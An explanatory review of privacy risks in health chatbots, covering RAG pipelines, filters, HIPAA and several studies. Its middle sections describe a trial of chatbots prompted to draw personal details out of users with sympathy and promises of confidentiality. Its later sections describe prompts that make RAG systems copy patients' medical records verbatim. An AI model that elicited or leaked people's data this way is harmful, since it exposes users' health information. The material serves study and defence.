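# Retrieval and automated filtering as protections against unintended personal disclosure in health chatbots

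## How a health chatbot takes in, looks up and repeats personal information

A health chatbot answers questions about symptoms, medicines and diagnoses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Hospitals run some health chatbots and app companies run others, but many people ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT. To get a useful answer, people usually have to reveal personal details such as their age, a medicine they take, or a symptom they may not have mentioned to anyone else.

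Unintended disclosure happens when personal information goes further than the person meant or expected, either because they shared more than they had planned or because the chatbot stored or repeated it. This is the most common ethical worry in the literature on mental health chatbots. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles and found that 62 discussed privacy and confidentiality, while 52 discussed safety and harm. Only 11 of the 101 used empirical methods such as surveys, so the worry has been discussed far more than it has been measured.

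Developers often propose two safeguards. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes the chatbot answer from a chosen set of documents, and automated filters scan messages and answers for sensitive content. The protection each can offer depends on how personal information moves through the system.

### One message, from the keyboard to the filter

Suppose a man types: "I'm 41. Dr Okafor at the Harbor Street clinic put me on aripiprazole last month and now I can't stop gambling. Is it the tablets?" His question is sensible because compulsive gambling is a known side effect of this drug. Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic, so its name hints at a psychiatric condition. He could lose his job or his marriage if the wrong person heard about the gambling.

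When a user's message reaches the server, the chatbot's operator already has all of it, and the company that rents out the server may have it too. Many systems then run the text through an input filter, which may be an identifier detector, a guard model or both.

An identifier detector marks text that points to a particular person, such as a name or a record number, so that other software can delete it or replace it with a placeholder. Simple detectors look for fixed patterns, which works for telephone numbers because they have a recognisable format. Others use a trained model that labels each word based on the words around it, so they can identify "Harbor" as part of a clinic's name. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which researchers have tested on medical text, works this way.

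A guard model is a language model trained to sort a whole message into the categories of a written policy, such as "private medical information" or "self-harm". It returns the classification without changing the message. The software around it, called the moderation layer, then blocks, edits, flags or allows the message.

A detector might replace the doctor's name, the clinic and perhaps the age in the man's message. It would leave "aripiprazole" and "gambling", because neither word identifies anyone. A guard model could recognise both as sensitive, but blocking the message would leave him without an answer, and cutting the two words would remove his question. The basic difficulty with filtering incoming health messages is that the answer often depends on the words a person would least like to see repeated. A filter on the operator's server also doesn't keep the message from the operator,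 which only a filter on the man's own phone could do.

### Looking up passages

If the chatbot uses RAG, it now searches a retrieval database, the store of documents from which it takes its passages. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies of such systems. It describes the core of the method as indexing vetted material, retrieving what is relevant to the question, and having the model write its answer from the retrieved material. This takes four steps, and the developer does the first two in advance.

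1. Splitting. The developer cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, since a whole drug leaflet would bury the one paragraph that matters.
2. Embedding. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The database stores the numbers along with the text.
3. Similarity search. The same model turns the man's question into numbers, and software looks for the passages whose numbers are closest. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths, which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. With toy lists of two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a leaflet passage on gambling at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.6 against a passage on clinic parking at (1, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.
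4. Prompt assembly. Software pastes the best few passages, the question and the developer's standing instructions into a single text, the prompt, and the language model writes its answer from that.

The similarity search and the prompt assembly can each send the man's words to another computer. Guan and colleagues point out that one question causes several transmissions. The query goes to the database, the passages come back, and the whole prompt goes to the language model, which in current systems often belongs to an outside company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The man sees one chatbot, but three or four organisations may handle the sentence about his gambling. Someone could also intercept it if the encryption is poor, though Guan and colleagues treat this as an ordinary network security problem rather than one specific to RAG.

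Retrieved passages pose a different kind of risk, and its size depends almost entirely on what the developer put in the database. Thyro-GenAI, a thyroid chatbot in the review, searches 61 clinical guidelines and textbooks, so its database contains no patient information to expose. Another system in the review searches electronic medical records for clinicians, and each search puts a patient's notes into the prompt. Similarity search ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question and does not check who may read them. If the Harbor Street clinic loaded all its patients' notes and did not restrict each search to the asker's own file, the best match for a question about aripiprazole and gambling could well be another patient's notes.

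Turning the notes into numerical embeddings does not make them anonymous either. Guan and colleagues describe embedding inversion, in which an attacker who obtains the embeddings reconstructs sensitive parts of the original text.

### The answer, and what stays behind

The model writes an answer, perhaps that the drug can cause urges to gamble and that he should ring his doctor before stopping it. The answer repeats his medicine and symptom on a screen that a partner or colleague might see. If the prompt contained another patient's notes, the answer may reveal details from those too. Guan and colleagues add two less obvious leaks. A model can combine details from several documents to reveal something that none of them stated. Answers also tend to be more confident and specific when a person's record is in the database, so an outsider can sometimes work out whether it is there. If the database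 belongs to a psychiatric clinic, that alone is a serious disclosure because it shows that the person is a patient.

An output filter checks the answer before it appears, using the same two kinds of tool. It has a fair chance of catching a stranger's telephone number, but the gambling is harder to filter because whether mentioning it is a breach depends on who sees it. This man needs to read the sentence "aripiprazole may be causing the gambling", but it would be a breach if the chatbot showed it to his employer with his name attached.

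Afterwards the operator usually keeps a log of the conversation to trace faults or check for abuse, and sometimes to train later models. Employees and contractors may be able to read the log, a court may order the operator to hand it over, and an intruder may copy it. If the software writes the log before the input filter runs, the log will contain the doctor's name and everything else the filter later removes.

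Some chatbots also have a saved memory, a set of facts about the user that the software adds to later prompts. It might now contain the entries "takes aripiprazole" and "has trouble with gambling". A month later, the man asks for help with a holiday budget while his daughter looks over his shoulder, and the chatbot advises him to stay away from casinos. Nobody attacked the system, and every component worked as designed.

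### Three routes of disclosure

Disclosures along this path happen by three routes, and a safeguard that works on one may be useless on another.

Elicitation means that the chatbot draws personal information out of the user, either by asking for it or by encouraging the user to confide. The man in the example volunteered everything, but he would probably have answered a follow-up question about his debts or his marriage. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite authors who expect some people to open up more readily to a chatbot than to a therapist, because anonymity protects them from stigma. A small study of people who believed they were talking to a computer supports this. Researchers have also run a randomised trial of chatbots that ask for personal information. Retrieval offers no obvious protection against elicitation, because choosing the documents behind an answer does not control what the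 chatbot asks. An output filter would have to block the question itself, which does not yet contain anything private.

Repetition means that the chatbot gives out information it already has access to, whether from its training data, a retrieval database or saved memory. Language models can memorise passages of their training data, and removing one person's details from a trained model is difficult. A retrieval database is easier to correct because the developer can delete a record or limit who can search it. Saved memory is easier still if the product lets users see and erase it. RAG gives the model good text to rely on instead of what it memorised, but it may also add a new store of private text for the model to repeat.

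The last route is exposure by the surrounding software, as when someone leaves a database open to the internet or gives the wrong people access to a log. This does not involve the language model, so neither a model that discloses less nor an output filter would prevent it. A filter helps only if it removes sensitive details before the software stores them. Guan and colleagues note that RAG gathers data from many places into one database, so a single breach can expose all of it.

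The review concentrates on deliberate attacks at the retrieval and generation stage, the stage most researchers have studied. That focus is reasonable for a hospital with a database to defend, but it is less helpful for disclosures that involve only a user and a chatbot that is working normally.

### Recall, precision and F1

To find out how well a filter works, evaluators run it on text in which people have already marked the sensitive items, and count. Recall is the share of the sensitive items present that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the items it flags that really are sensitive. F1 combines the two in one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

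F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Take an invented batch of patient messages containing 200 identifiers, and two detectors.

| | Items flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 164 | 164 | 36 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Detector B | 244 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The two detectors have the same F1 score, but only Detector A lets identifiers through. Detector B blacks out 44 harmless words, which is annoying and may spoil some answers. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although they usually aren't equally important for privacy.

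An overall score also doesn't show which items the detector missed. If 160 of the 200 identifiers are dates and telephone numbers and the other 40 are names, all 36 of Detector A's misses could be names. It would then have caught only 4 of the 40 names, but its F1 would still be 0.90.

Recall also counts individual identifiers rather than the people harmed when they are disclosed. A message with five identifiers is safe only if the detector catches all five. If recall is 0.82 and misses are independent, the detector catches all five in about 37% of such messages (0.82⁵). The other 63% would go through with at least one identifier showing.

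A filter's score measures only how well it finds the details that evaluators marked. If they marked only identifiers, a detector could score a perfect 1.00 on the man's message without flagging the gambling.

### Contextual integrity

A list of sensitive words can't settle whether the gambling should have been removed. In the 2000s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to judge such cases, which she calls contextual integrity. On her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its original setting, rather than that it is secret or under a person's control. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, say, or by legal order). The man telling Dr Okafor about his gambling fits the norms of medicine, but the clinic passing the same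 information to his bank would violate them. On this account, the remark about casinos was a disclosure, even though the chatbot was talking to the man who had supplied the fact, because his daughter had become a recipient. The account also suggests a limit on filters, since most of them process little besides the text, which often doesn't show who is reading.

### What US health privacy law covers

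The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) takes a simpler approach, based on who holds the information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), the Rule binds health care providers that carry out certain transactions electronically, health plans, and clearinghouses, which convert data between formats for the other two. It also binds their "business associates", contractors that handle patient data for them under a written agreement. The Rule covers protected health information (PHI), which is information held by one of these organisations about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or reasonably could.

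An organisation may treat a record as no longer identifiable if an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and does not actually know that the remainder could identify the patient. The list in HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs as follows:

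- names, places smaller than a state (with an exception for some three-digit ZIP codes), dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, code or characteristic

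Much of the man's message could stay under this list, including his age. Dr Okafor's name could stay too, because the requirement covers patients and their relatives, employers and households, but not their doctors. The list has no separate entry for clinics, and HHS allows "Newark, NJ" to stay in a patient's intake notes when it is unclear what the place refers to. Yet a colleague who knew which doctor he saw might recognise him at once. HHS warns that a narrative of a patient's history or lifestyle can readily identify the patient, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some people consider the list outdated.

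The list does not apply to most consumer chatbots anyway. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology and another expert told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly do not count as covered entities. A company is also not a business associate when a member of the public signs up with it directly, because it is not working for a hospital or an insurer in that case. The law firm Holland & Hart warns providers in *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* that the same chatbot's legal position may be entirely different in a consumer account than in an enterprise account. HIPAA would probably have protected the man's message if he had typed it into a tool that his clinic had contracted for.

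The Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps not covered by HIPAA to tell their users and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when a breach exposes identifiable health data. In its *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021), the FTC interpreted "breach" to include an app sharing such data without the user's authorisation. The FTC has since withdrawn that statement, partly because a 2024 rulemaking superseded it, according to its *Rescission of Policy Statement*. The duty to notify arises only after a breach and does not limit what a chatbot may ask.

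More medical records will soon be able to move from systems that HIPAA protects to apps that it doesn't. HHS published an amended Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, which takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office. The amended rule gives providers 15 days to fulfill a patient's records request and makes transfers to personal health apps free, as Pennic (2026) reported in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. It may well improve data sharing and the coordination of care, as Paula Stannard, the official in charge of enforcing HIPAA, is "convinced" it will, according to Hughes (2026) in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. But the Privacy Rule already leaves health data unprotected when they flow onward to third parties, according to the Congressional Research Service,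 and a patient who moves a full record into a consumer app gives its chatbot far more to store and repeat than one message about some tablets would.

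## A randomised trial of chatbots that ask for personal information

A developer can change how much a chatbot asks about its users by editing a few lines of text, so this kind of questioning is fairly easy to study by experiment. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots set up to extract personal information with an ordinary one, in an experiment with 502 people. Participants could talk about anything, so this was not a trial of health chatbots, but it did count what they actually revealed.

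### How the trial worked

The researchers made twelve chatbots by combining three openly available language models with four system prompts, which are standing instructions from the developer that users normally don't see. The models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All three models ran on the university's own computers so that no outside company would receive what people said.

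The benign chatbot had an ordinary prompt to chat with users. The direct chatbot was instructed to ask for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit chatbot had to deal with the person's request first and then ask. The reciprocal chatbot did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and promised confidentiality. The models asked for personal information despite their built-in tendency not to.

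Zhan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of using the chatbot. They learned the real purpose afterwards and could then withdraw their data.

To measure disclosure, the researchers ran NuExtract, a language model that extracts specified facts from text, on every conversation. They counted the items it found across 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. As a check, one researcher also marked 60 conversations by hand. NuExtract's agreement with those marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Microsoft's Presidio, an older identifier detector, scored only 0.32 on the same check, which suggests it would be a poor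 filter for chatbot conversations.

The score counts a hobby and a diagnosis as one item each. People revealed their age, hobbies and country most often, and health conditions and income less often. The trial is therefore better evidence about ordinary personal details than about medical information.

### What people revealed

| Chatbot | Personal information collected | People confirmed to have given false details |
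|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, usually close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | 4 |

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected similar amounts of personal information. Every other difference in the middle column was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most. The two may have collected similar amounts because in 54.1% of conversations the direct chatbot, without being told to, dealt with the person's request before asking for information.

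Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the most effective strategy, which is a little misleading because the reciprocal chatbot collected less personal information than the other two that asked for it. But people minded less and lied less with the reciprocal chatbot. They rated it a lower privacy risk than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, and they trusted it about as much as the benign one. Participants showed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbot, and one person felt "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot.

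The figures on lying come from a check against Prolific's records. Of 70 people who admitted giving false details, the researchers could check the claims of 41 and confirmed that 40 had made something up. Of those 40, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot. Some of what these two chatbots collected was therefore false, and it is unclear whether they collected more true facts than the reciprocal chatbot did.

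This matters for health chatbots because many developers want them to be sympathetic. The three chatbots that asked for personal information did so about equally often, so the trial partly separates the effect of asking from the effect of manner. Asking seems to account for most of the information people gave. When a chatbot that asked was also sympathetic, people gave somewhat less, but what they gave was more truthful and they felt safer giving it. No group had a sympathetic chatbot that didn't ask, so the trial can't show whether sympathy alone would lead people to disclose more. It also can't separate the effect of sympathy from that of the promise of confidentiality, since the same prompt contained both.

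The larger Llama model collected more personal information than either of the smaller ones. It often asked several questions at once, and people noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. All three models date from 2023 or 2024. Today's much stronger models may well be better at collecting personal information, though that is a guess.

In a follow-up, 50 new people saw an optional form offering a more personal conversation in return for their details. Only 12 of them (24%) filled in anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people told the user-benefit chatbot something personal, as did 40 of 43 with the reciprocal chatbot. People also gave the chatbots more detail. Answers on the form included a liking for country music, while someone who wanted honeymoon advice told the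 reciprocal chatbot that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother opposed the marriage. The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because the researchers chose the two most successful versions and because people saw the form before they had received any help. These two factors are unlikely to account for a gap of about 70 percentage points.

### Why people tell chatbots about their health

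*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) is closer to the health setting. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the US who had asked general chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Eleven had given the chatbot personal details. One described her symptoms to Gemini during an abortion at home, and another shared hormone test results.

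The interviewees gave three reasons for sharing more than they would elsewhere. The chatbot asked follow-up questions, and one participant called ChatGPT "the only place where it would proactively ask me for information". The conversation also felt intimate. Finally, people wanted answers that fitted their own case, and they expected to have to give details such as their age or city to get them.

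These reasons closely match the trial's three strategies, but the two studies share two authors and may share some assumptions. Interviews can't show how much each reason contributes. Most of the 18 participants were cautious in some way, and 15 had deliberately withheld something. One wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to.

Some people also misunderstand who is protecting them. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 US adults who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants confused the chatbot's apparent empathy with human accountability, and wrongly believed that laws such as HIPAA covered what they said. By contrast, most of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed either didn't know what rules applied or had little faith in them.

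### The study that found less willingness

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) tested the common expectation that people open up more readily to a machine, and found no support for it. The study asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor online or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. All three consultations followed the same script, which ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information and how uninhibited they felt.

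People were less willing to disclose personal information to the chatbot than to the doctor in person (p < 0.001). Average willingness was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor online and 3.85 with the chatbot.

The abstract goes further and says that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots "than to humans". That is too broad, because the difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant (p = 0.150). The comparison was also weak because many people in the online doctor group apparently didn't believe they were chatting with a human. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, they gave an average of 5.12 out of 7, not far below the 5.92 in the chatbot group.

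The result contradicts the general claim that people talk more freely to machines, but not the trial, which never compared a chatbot with a doctor. A person may well prefer to confide in a doctor and still answer a chatbot's questions when no doctor is available. Alsaad and colleagues also recorded only what people said they would do in an imagined conversation, while participants in the trial actually gave personal details to chatbots they thought were asking for too much. That behaviour deserves more weight in predicting disclosure. The trial's weakness is that most of the information it counted was less sensitive than a question about hallucinations.

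Alsaad and colleagues also have the opposite worry from the trial's team. They want patients to tell medical chatbots more, so they recommend building trust first, using natural language and adding phrases such as "Tell me more". Several of these features resemble the reciprocal prompt, which the trial treated as an attack. Both concerns are reasonable. A patient who hides hallucinations from a clinic's chatbot may get worse care, but the same warm phrasing in a careless company's app may draw out details the patient later regrets sharing.

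### Asking for less, and asking permission

The easiest safeguard to add would be a line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to ask only for what it needs. Zhan and colleagues did not test such a line, but their trial gives it some indirect support by showing that the system prompt largely controls how much a chatbot asks. In 84.9% of conversations with an ordinary prompt, the same three models rarely asked for personal information.

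The Mistral chatbots asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then tended to drift away from their instructions, so an instruction to hold back might lapse too. A developer who wants the data also has no reason to include one, and users can't easily check whether it is there. Zhan and colleagues suggest that companies hosting other people's chatbots should audit them for this kind of prompt, but that is also only a proposal.

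Kaleva and colleagues recommend that chatbots ask for explicit consent when a conversation turns sensitive, gently discourage oversharing and warn people about legal risks. These ideas came from the interviews, and the researchers did not build or test them. Consent requests might work, since 38 of the 50 people given the form in the trial declined to provide data when it was clear they could continue without doing so. But they made that choice before starting a conversation, and someone halfway through describing a frightening symptom may agree to anything that gets them an answer.

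### Warnings and help with editing

Researchers have tested warnings that appear before a message is sent, but only on a small scale. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do office-style tasks with a copy of ChatGPT. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, telephone number, physical address, Social Security number or date of birth. The student could remove the detail, make it vaguer, replace it with a fake one or send it anyway.

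Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, nine tried to send something that it flagged. Three of them anonymised everything flagged, five anonymised some of it and one sent it all. The students always worked without the panel first, and the private details belonged to invented people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the panel fairly clearly got students to think about privacy, which they had been ignoring.

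The more important result for health is that only one student looked for sensitive details beyond those flagged by the panel, which Hadi Nezhad and colleagues had deliberately designed to ignore health and financial information. Four others noticed some unflagged details, such as an insurance number, or said there might be more, but did nothing. A warning tool that recognises only identifiers could therefore lead people to think the rest of a medical message is safe to send. Any tool built on an identifier detector alone, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, would carry that risk.

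Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *Rescriber*, a browser extension that helps people edit a message before it goes to ChatGPT. It highlights personal details and offers to replace each with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase. In one example, a request for a day's itinerary in New York includes the writer's full home address, and the tool replaces the address with "near Central Park", which is enough to plan the day. One version ran on a small model on the user's own computer, so the original text need not leave the machine. Another used GPT-4o for comparison.

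Twelve people tried both versions, and both reduced unnecessary disclosure. The GPT-4o version caught more, but people liked the two about equally. This is encouraging for privacy, because a tool that sends the unedited message to a remote model has already disclosed it. It is also slightly worrying, because users said that catching everything mattered more to them than avoiding false alarms, yet they did not strongly prefer the version that caught more.

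*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports the largest test of editing, a randomised experiment with 188 people. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a topic many would rather not discuss with an employer. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely before the researchers received it. A second group could also accept suggestions from an AI that marked identifying details, and a third could not edit.

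People with AI suggestions cut the number of identifying details by 41.2%, while people who edited freely increased it by 2.6%, partly because some added to their answers. About 71% of the people with suggestions reduced their identifying details, compared with about 23% of the free editors. The researchers found no significant loss in the quality of the answers. The results are good evidence against relying on people to protect themselves with an edit button alone.

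The suggestions were least effective for the people who had revealed the most. The quarter of people who had revealed the least began with an average of 3.5 identifying details and removed 62% of them. The quarter who had revealed the most began with an average of 13.3 and removed 36%, which would leave roughly eight or nine. If the same is true of health chatbots, the people who confide the most would still be the most exposed after editing.

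The timing of the edits also limits what this experiment shows about health chatbots. Li and colleagues let people edit after the conversation, when the chatbot had already received everything. A similar tool in a health app could remove personal details from what the operator keeps, but the operator would already have seen them. Editing before sending, as with Rescriber, avoids this problem but creates another, because the chatbot has to answer the edited message.

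The man who asked about aripiprazole and gambling could replace his doctor's name with "my doctor" without any loss, but hiding the drug's name would spoil the answer, whether he or a filter did it. Participants in the interview experiment did not face this choice because they were not waiting for advice that depended on the details they removed.

### Why good documents don't stop the questions

Retrieval only supplies passages for the answer. Whether the chatbot then asks "How old are you, and where do you live?" depends on the model's training and the system prompt, and replacing ordinary web pages with clinical guidelines changes neither.

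Good documents may even lead a chatbot to ask more questions. Guidelines for clinicians often list what to ask a patient, so a model with one in its prompt has a list of questions it can use. Retrieval also tends to work better when the user is specific. If the man typed only that he couldn't stop gambling, the closest passages would probably be about gambling addiction, and the search might never return the leaflet on his medicine. A developer who wanted better answers would have a sensible reason to make the chatbot ask about medicines first.

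A developer could put a document in the database that tells the chatbot which questions to avoid. This might work, but the protection would come from the instruction, and a system prompt could give the same instruction more reliably because the search would not have to find it.

### The cost of asking too little

A serious argument against making health chatbots ask for less information is that people often leave out what matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

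When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The researchers chose the models partly to represent systems that search the internet when answering, so access to outside text evidently did not fix the problem.

Missing information was part of the reason. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message described the situation only partly, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. These people were acting out a scenario and had no privacy to protect, so a real patient with an embarrassing condition might leave out more.

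But more questions would have recovered only some of the lost accuracy. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of cases. Better questioning could have prevented at most the fall from 94.9% to that level, and some of that fall came from models misreading what people wrote. The larger fall, from about 70% to below 34.5%, came from people not picking out a right answer that the model had already mentioned. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking for more personal information seems unlikely to reliably prevent that. GPT-4o and the other two models are well behind current ones, which may ask better questions and give more consistent advice.

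OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health released in 2025, gives higher scores to models that seek missing context, so developers already have a reason to make models ask questions. Asking is good medical practice, and a chatbot that never asked how long a headache had lasted would be dangerous. But a developer who trained a model to do well on that measure alone would have little reason to teach it when to stop asking.

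The trade-off is easier for some details than for others. One participant in the trial wanted advice about changing jobs, and the user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills, and would probably have answered those without concern. A health chatbot rarely needs a name or street address either. It doesn't need the user's town, but it may need their country. One of the models that Bean and colleagues tested gave a user in the UK the Australian emergency number.

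Protecting privacy is hardest when the most private question is also the most useful. A good chatbot should probably ask the man whether he gambled before he started taking aripiprazole, what other medicines he takes and whether he has thought about harming himself. An instruction to ask only for what is necessary would permit all of these questions, and a consent request would only let him refuse help. Much of the protection has to come later and depends on what the operator stores and who can see it, including whether a product such as ChatGPT puts his answers in its saved memories or its separate health space.

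## An experiment on whether retrieval reduces or adds to leaks

Retrieval does little about what a chatbot asks, but most of its supporters are interested in what goes into the answer. Tejas Mathai, a staff scientist at the US National Institutes of Health, made their case in *An Additional Layer of Security Against Privacy-Related Risks*, an August 2025 article from the Radiological Society of North America. Mathai said a RAG system can run retrieved text through a filter separate from the language model, and can compare answers with the source documents to find any that deviate from them. According to the article, a developer can keep the system current by updating the database, which "does not need to contain PII or PHI".

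If an answer comes only from a vetted leaflet, it can't contain a stranger's diagnosis, because the leaflet doesn't contain one. Comparing answers with their sources is much weaker protection because it checks accuracy, so an answer copied word for word from another patient's notes will pass. Mathai gave no measurements and acknowledged that intruders can breach or alter the database.

Germany's data protection authorities make a narrower case for retrieval in guidance from their joint conference, the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They point out that documents are easy to delete and that retrieval may let an operator use a smaller model trained on less personal data. But they warn that retrieval doesn't change what the model has already learned. Ideally, the documents would supply all the facts and the model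 only the language, though developers don't always achieve this.

What a model has learned matters most when a developer has trained it on patients' notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of US family doctors, all with at least one sensitive diagnosis. When they gave the model a patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice, roughly what an appointment reminder contains, it reproduced text from that patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs. The outputs also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who hadn't with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, about 36% of the copied text was standard wording that reveals little. When given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model revealed diagnoses no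 better than chance.

A developer who kept those notes out of training and had the chatbot look them up when needed would avoid this particular leak. Whether that is an improvement depends on how easily the notes leak from the database.

### Drawing private text out of a database

*The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether an outsider could draw private text out of a retrieval database and whether retrieval makes a model repeat less of its training data.

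The database test used two RAG systems, one built on about 200,000 dialogues between patients and doctors and the other on about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Each dialogue or email was a single record, and the system retrieved the two records closest to each prompt. The answers came from one of two sizes of Llama 2, an open model, or from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The imagined attacker could only send messages and read replies, as any member of the public could.

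Each prompt combined text that steered the search towards certain records with an instruction to reproduce what the search had found. In the untargeted version, the steering text was a scrap of random web text, which brought up a wide variety of records. In the targeted version, it named a disease or resembled the words that usually come before a telephone number or email address. A prompt succeeded if the reply contained at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) copied directly from the database.

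| Database | Model | Successful untargeted prompts (of 250) | Successful targeted prompts (of 250) | Targeted items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | Llama 2 7B | 107 | 118 | 89 dialogues |
| | Llama 2 13B | 96 | 54 | 41 dialogues |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 115 | 183 | 148 dialogues |
| Emails | Llama 2 7B | 54 | 46 | 107 contact details |
| | Llama 2 13B | 95 | 117 | 256 contact details |
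| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 116 | 129 | 205 contact details |

GPT-3.5 Turbo copied from the medical dialogues in 73% of the targeted attempts. Zeng and colleagues printed one reply that repeated a 19-year-old's account of two pituitary tumours and daily headaches. Another gave a patient's first name and described the course of their muscle disease since childhood.

The model can leak these records without having memorised them, because they are already in its prompt. Developers train models to follow instructions, and nothing in the prompt marks a stranger's record as off limits. That may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably the best of the three at following instructions, leaked the most medical text. Retrieving more records made surprisingly little difference. When Zeng and colleagues raised the number per prompt from one to four, the models tended to copy only part of one record.

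Most people who use a health chatbot aren't deliberately trying to extract anyone's records. A smaller comparison in the same study is closer to ordinary use. When the researchers asked about diseases without telling the model to reproduce anything, 46 prompts still produced text copied from the medical dialogues, compared with 127 when they added their most effective instruction for copying text. Some of the copied text may have been harmless advice, since each dialogue contains the doctor's reply as well as the patient's message. But a person who only wanted to know about a disease could apparently receive part of somebody else's consultation.

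### Getting training data out of the model

For the other half of the study, Zeng and colleagues needed a model whose training data they could inspect, so they chose GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model trained on a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts designed to bring out contact details. They also gave it the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training examples and checked whether its continuations closely resembled the originals.

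They repeated this with different text in front of the prompt. Some of this text came from retrieval databases outside the model's training data, including a set of emails from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. For comparison, they also tried a short string of random characters and an instruction not to produce sensitive content.

| Text in front of the prompt | Email addresses from training | Telephone numbers from training | Passages reconstructed (of 1,000) |
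|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 211 |
| Instruction to avoid sensitive content | 252 | 7 | 203 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved W3C emails | 4 | 17 | 33 |

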